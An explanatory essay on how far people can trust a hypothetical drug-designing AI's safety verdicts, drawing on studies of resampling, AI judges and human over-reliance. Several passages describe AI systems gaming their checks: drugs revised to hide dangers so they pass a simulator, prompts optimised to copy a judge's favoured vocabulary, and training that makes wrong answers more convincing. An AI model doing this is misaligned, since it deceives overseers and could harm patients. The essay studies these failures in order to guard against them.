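ScienceAI can write new recipes quickly, so people may want to replace the drugs that fail. Suppose they discard the 5 that the simulator flagged, ask for 5 more, and continue until 100 drugs have passed. If each new batch has the same mix of drugs as the first, the simulator again misses half of the harmful ones, so about 5.3 percent of the drugs that pass are harmful, however many batches people request.

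Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. If people let ScienceAI make up to n attempts at a drug and adopt the first one that passes, their chance of ending up with a good drug is

(share that is good and passes / share that passes) × (1 − (1 − share that passes)ⁿ).

With the simulator, the chance is (0.90 / 0.95) × (1 − 0.05ⁿ), which is 90 percent with one attempt, 94.5 percent with two, and never more than 94.7 percent. The limit exists because further attempts make it more likely that some drug passes without making a passing drug safer.

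The risk may even rise with each attempt, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose the 100 drugs treat 100 different diseases. For 80 of the diseases, all of ScienceAI's drugs are good. For the other 20, half are harmful, so 10 of the 100 drugs are harmful, as before. Every drug the simulator flags is for one of these 20 hard diseases. Its replacement has a 50 percent chance of being harmful, and a one-in-three chance even if it passes the simulator. If people keep replacing flagged drugs until every disease has one that passes, 6.7 percent of the adopted drugs are harmful.

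Programming tasks show a similar pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave language models up to 200 attempts at each task and accepted the first program that passed a set of tests. A correct program earned one point, and a faulty program that passed lost between zero and eight. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and faulty programs were more likely to pass the tests on them. When faulty programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing, and could be zero for weak models. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that generating more solutions did not eliminate those that passed an automatic check but failed a manual one. These false positives were more common on harder problems.

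A better version of ScienceAI would produce fewer harmful drugs, but the simulator might miss a larger share of them. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming tasks and found that 1.5 percent of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31 percent of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes is still more likely to be correct if it comes from a strong model, because strong models write fewer faulty programs. But developers would have to measure the reporter's miss rate again for each new version of ScienceAI.

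People could also ask for probabilities and pick the drug with the lowest stated risk. This works only if the reporter's most extreme estimates are accurate, because picking the lowest number also favours drugs whose risk the reporter badly underestimates. Iyengar shows that choosing the highest-scoring answer can help or hurt accuracy. On a set of maths problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent when AI judges only accepted or rejected answers. On difficult science questions, it was right only about 43 percent of the time, less often than an answer that a single judge had accepted.

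### Revising drugs until they pass

Instead of replacing the five flagged drugs, ScienceAI could revise each one until it passes the simulator. If the revisions remove the danger, 5 of the 100 drugs are still harmful. But if they remove only the signs that toxicologists would recognise, all 10 harmful drugs remain harmful and all 100 drugs pass. The risk per adopted drug returns to 10 percent, and people who adopt everything that passes take 10 harmful drugs instead of one.

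A revision that hides the danger passes just as well as one that removes it, and may be easier to find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from a system that identified defects. An AI judge scored the system's explanations, and an automatic procedure revised the system's instructions to raise the score. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

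*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds that the procedure found the judge's bias towards certain words without being directed to it, because copying vocabulary was an easier way to score well than becoming more precise. The developers then tried to improve the judge in six rounds, using 54 collections of code that experts had labelled. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's criteria brought no improvement, and the only gain came from constraining the order in which it wrote its output.

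An honest reporter protects better against this, because ScienceAI cannot get a drug accepted by hiding a danger it knows about. ScienceAI can still produce a drug whose danger it does not recognise, and repeated revision may produce more such drugs.

### Training ScienceAI to pass

Developers might want to train ScienceAI to propose drugs that get a "yes" more often. With an honest reporter, this would reward drugs that ScienceAI itself considers safe, but with a human simulator, it would reward any drug that toxicologists would consider safe, including drugs whose dangers they cannot see. Christiano and colleagues point out that, in the SmartVault example, a human simulator restores the AI system's incentive to fool people, which the reporter was supposed to remove.

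Training can exploit a blind spot much more thoroughly than choosing among finished drugs. Wahi notes that choosing can only return something the system would have produced anyway. Suppose one in a billion of ScienceAI's drugs is deadly in a way that looks perfect to toxicologists. Someone who picks the best-looking of 100 candidates gets such a drug at most once in ten million picks. Training changes what ScienceAI produces, so it could make these drugs common.

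In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without working through the problems, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent.

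After training, the judge's approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. The judge accepted about 96 percent of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65 to 91 percent. A correct answer had been about 1.5 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, and was now less than 1.1 times as likely. Other judges missed many of the same errors. When Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree, they still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers.

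The problem was much smaller when the model was usually right. When Zhou let it reason normally, its accuracy was about 84 percent, and the gap between that and the judge's pass rate was less than 9 points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. If 10 percent of ScienceAI's drugs are harmful, the gap is therefore at most 10 points, which happens when every drug passes.

Zhou also found a remedy. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before considering the model's, it accepted only about 1 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when it was only told to redo the calculation. Training against this stricter judge did not teach the model to fool it. But the method works only if the judge can solve the problem, and no toxicologist can work out what ScienceAI's drug does. It might still help with parts of the question. For instance, a second AI system could predict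 what the body turns the drug into before seeing ScienceAI's answer.

Wahi advises keeping some evidence out of the optimisation. Health authorities could let ScienceAI use one reporter while it designs drugs, and reserve a different reporter and laboratory tests for the final decision. The two reporters might share blind spots with each other, as Zhou's three judges did, so the laboratory tests would probably be stronger evidence.

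### Do people notice when answers are wrong?

The calculations so far assume that people do exactly what the reporter's answers imply. In practice, they may override some answers and accept others too readily. Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean accepting advice more often than its accuracy warrants.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the most relevant experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant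 argued for the wrong answer in both groups.

When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, their trust depended on the assistant's record. An assistant that had been right four times talked 67 percent of them out of their correct answer, compared with 21 percent for one that had been wrong four times. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the accurate assistant and 48 percent for the inaccurate one, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, participants were unsure about the last question, and both kinds of assistant persuaded about 90 percent of them.

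Trust was usually high from the first conversation, and people lost it only when they saw the assistant make mistakes. People deciding about ScienceAI's drugs might see no mistakes for thirty years. They would also be unsure of their own opinions, which makes them easier to mislead. Across the four experiments, the assistant was about 17 points more persuasive arguing for the truth than against it when people were 90 percent confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive when they were 50 percent confident.

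People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade. This may not apply to toxicologists, since very few participants considered their knowledge advanced. The students also had no money at stake, and the assistant was instructed to be as persuasive as possible. ScienceAI's developers would presumably not instruct it to do this, though training it on human approval might have a similar effect.

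A conversation with the assistant persuaded 42 percent of participants to drop a correct answer they had been confident in, compared with 17 percent for a one-line message giving the assistant's answer. This is another reason to have ScienceAI give short answers, at least when people cannot check what it tells them.

### Do explanations help?

Asking ScienceAI to explain its answers may not stop people from trusting them too readily. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that explanations could make the problem worse. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation from an AI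 model.

| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | about 11% | about 9% | about 21% |

The last two rows follow from the groups' average scores. People with explanations missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. This partly offset the missed errors, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups and would not have shown the problem on its own. People with explanations accepted more answers, and a larger share of those answers were wrong, so the total number of wrong answers they accepted also rose.

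This experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. The researchers told the model to justify whatever answer it received, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. Participants believed that a second AI system was checking the first and had little reason to care about the result, and professionals might have been more careful. But a human simulator would put ScienceAI's users in a similar position, because it would argue convincingly for any drug that toxicologists were inclined to accept.

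Explanations help on some tasks, but Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that they help only to the extent that they let people check the advice. Suppose an AI system reports that there is a path through a maze. If it highlights the path, anyone can trace it to see whether it works. If it instead lists the features of the maze that influenced its answer, people learn something about the system but still do not know whether the path exists.

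Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from other researchers' experiments. On all 5 tasks where the explanation allowed people to check the answer, people working with the AI system did better than either did alone. This happened on only 3 of the other 24 tasks, and on those 3, people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence did as well, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. How far an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of judgement.

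The maze also shows why a warning about a drug may be easier to check than a reassurance. A highlighted path proves that a path exists, but no single drawing proves that there is none. If ScienceAI says a drug is dangerous because it releases a certain poison at body temperature, a chemist can warm a sample and look for the poison. But if ScienceAI explains why the drug is safe, the chemist can check each of its reasons and still not know whether it has left out a danger.

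Organisations often give users a general warning that the AI system may be wrong, which is simpler than giving explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to AI advisers that companies, hospitals and other organisations provide. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A doctor might doubt ScienceAI's answer but be too busy to check it, or check it and still miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only two looked at doubt and six at checking, so when an intervention failed, researchers often could not tell why.

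General warnings had weak and mixed effects. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. Links to sources worked better, probably because they made checking easier. Telling people where a system tends to fail also looked promising, and in one study it helped them catch errors on three kinds of task. For ScienceAI, a note that its predictions about liver damage have often been wrong would probably be more useful than a reminder that it can make mistakes. But its developers could write such a note only about harms that appear quickly enough for people to have counted its wrong predictions.

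### When a "no" is enough

The main argument for asking ScienceAI questions is that people could act on a "no", as the owners of the SmartVault could. Health authorities, for example, could reject a drug that ScienceAI called unsafe even if no toxicologist could follow the reason.

This argument is strongest if people use the answers only to reject drugs they would otherwise have adopted. Suppose they still pick 10 of the 100 at random, but drop any that get a "no" and do not replace them. They end up with an average of 8.6 good drugs and 0.2 harmful ones using the honest reporter, or 9 good and 0.5 harmful using the human simulator. Both are safer than the 9 good drugs and 1 harmful one they had before. Under this rule, even a reporter that answered at random could not increase the number of harmful drugs, though it could deprive people of good ones.

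Truthful answers may not make the system safer to rely on, because people may treat a "yes" as permission. They might adopt drugs they would never have considered, or drop other precautions. Suppose a clinical trial would catch 8 of the 10 harmful drugs and miss 2. If people skipped the trial for drugs the simulator passed, 5 harmful drugs would get through. If they skipped it for drugs the honest reporter passed, 2 would get through, the same number as with the trial alone, so they would save time but gain no safety. If they used both the honest reporter and the trial, and each missed harms independently of the other, the expected number would fall to 0.4. In practice, both might well miss the same harms, because harms that take decades to appear are hard for a trial to detect and may be hard for ScienceAI to predict.

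Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what people would do without the answers. If they would have adopted all 100 drugs anyway, perhaps because competitors were doing so, either reporter would reduce the number of harmful drugs adopted, from ten to five or two. If they would have refused them all, either reporter could only add to the harm, and the only argument for asking would be the good drugs they gained. The studies by Irons and by Jones and their colleagues suggest that a reassuring answer can easily change what people do, so a promise to use the answers only for rejecting drugs might be hard to keep, especially while patients were dying of cancers that a rejected or untried drug might have prevented.

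People who want to adopt more drugs can still limit the total harm by setting a maximum number before they see the answers. If they cannot tell which reporter they have, the cautious choice is to assume it is the human simulator and adopt fewer than 19 of the drugs that pass. They could raise the maximum as trials and early use provide evidence about the first few.

Health authorities could also create some of the feedback that Jones and colleagues found people need by mixing in disguised old drugs whose harms took decades to discover. They could then show the decision-makers which ones they had wrongly approved, giving them a reason to lose trust before a new drug did any damage. As with errors planted in research papers, this would also give a rough estimate, perhaps too low, of how many harmful drugs get through.
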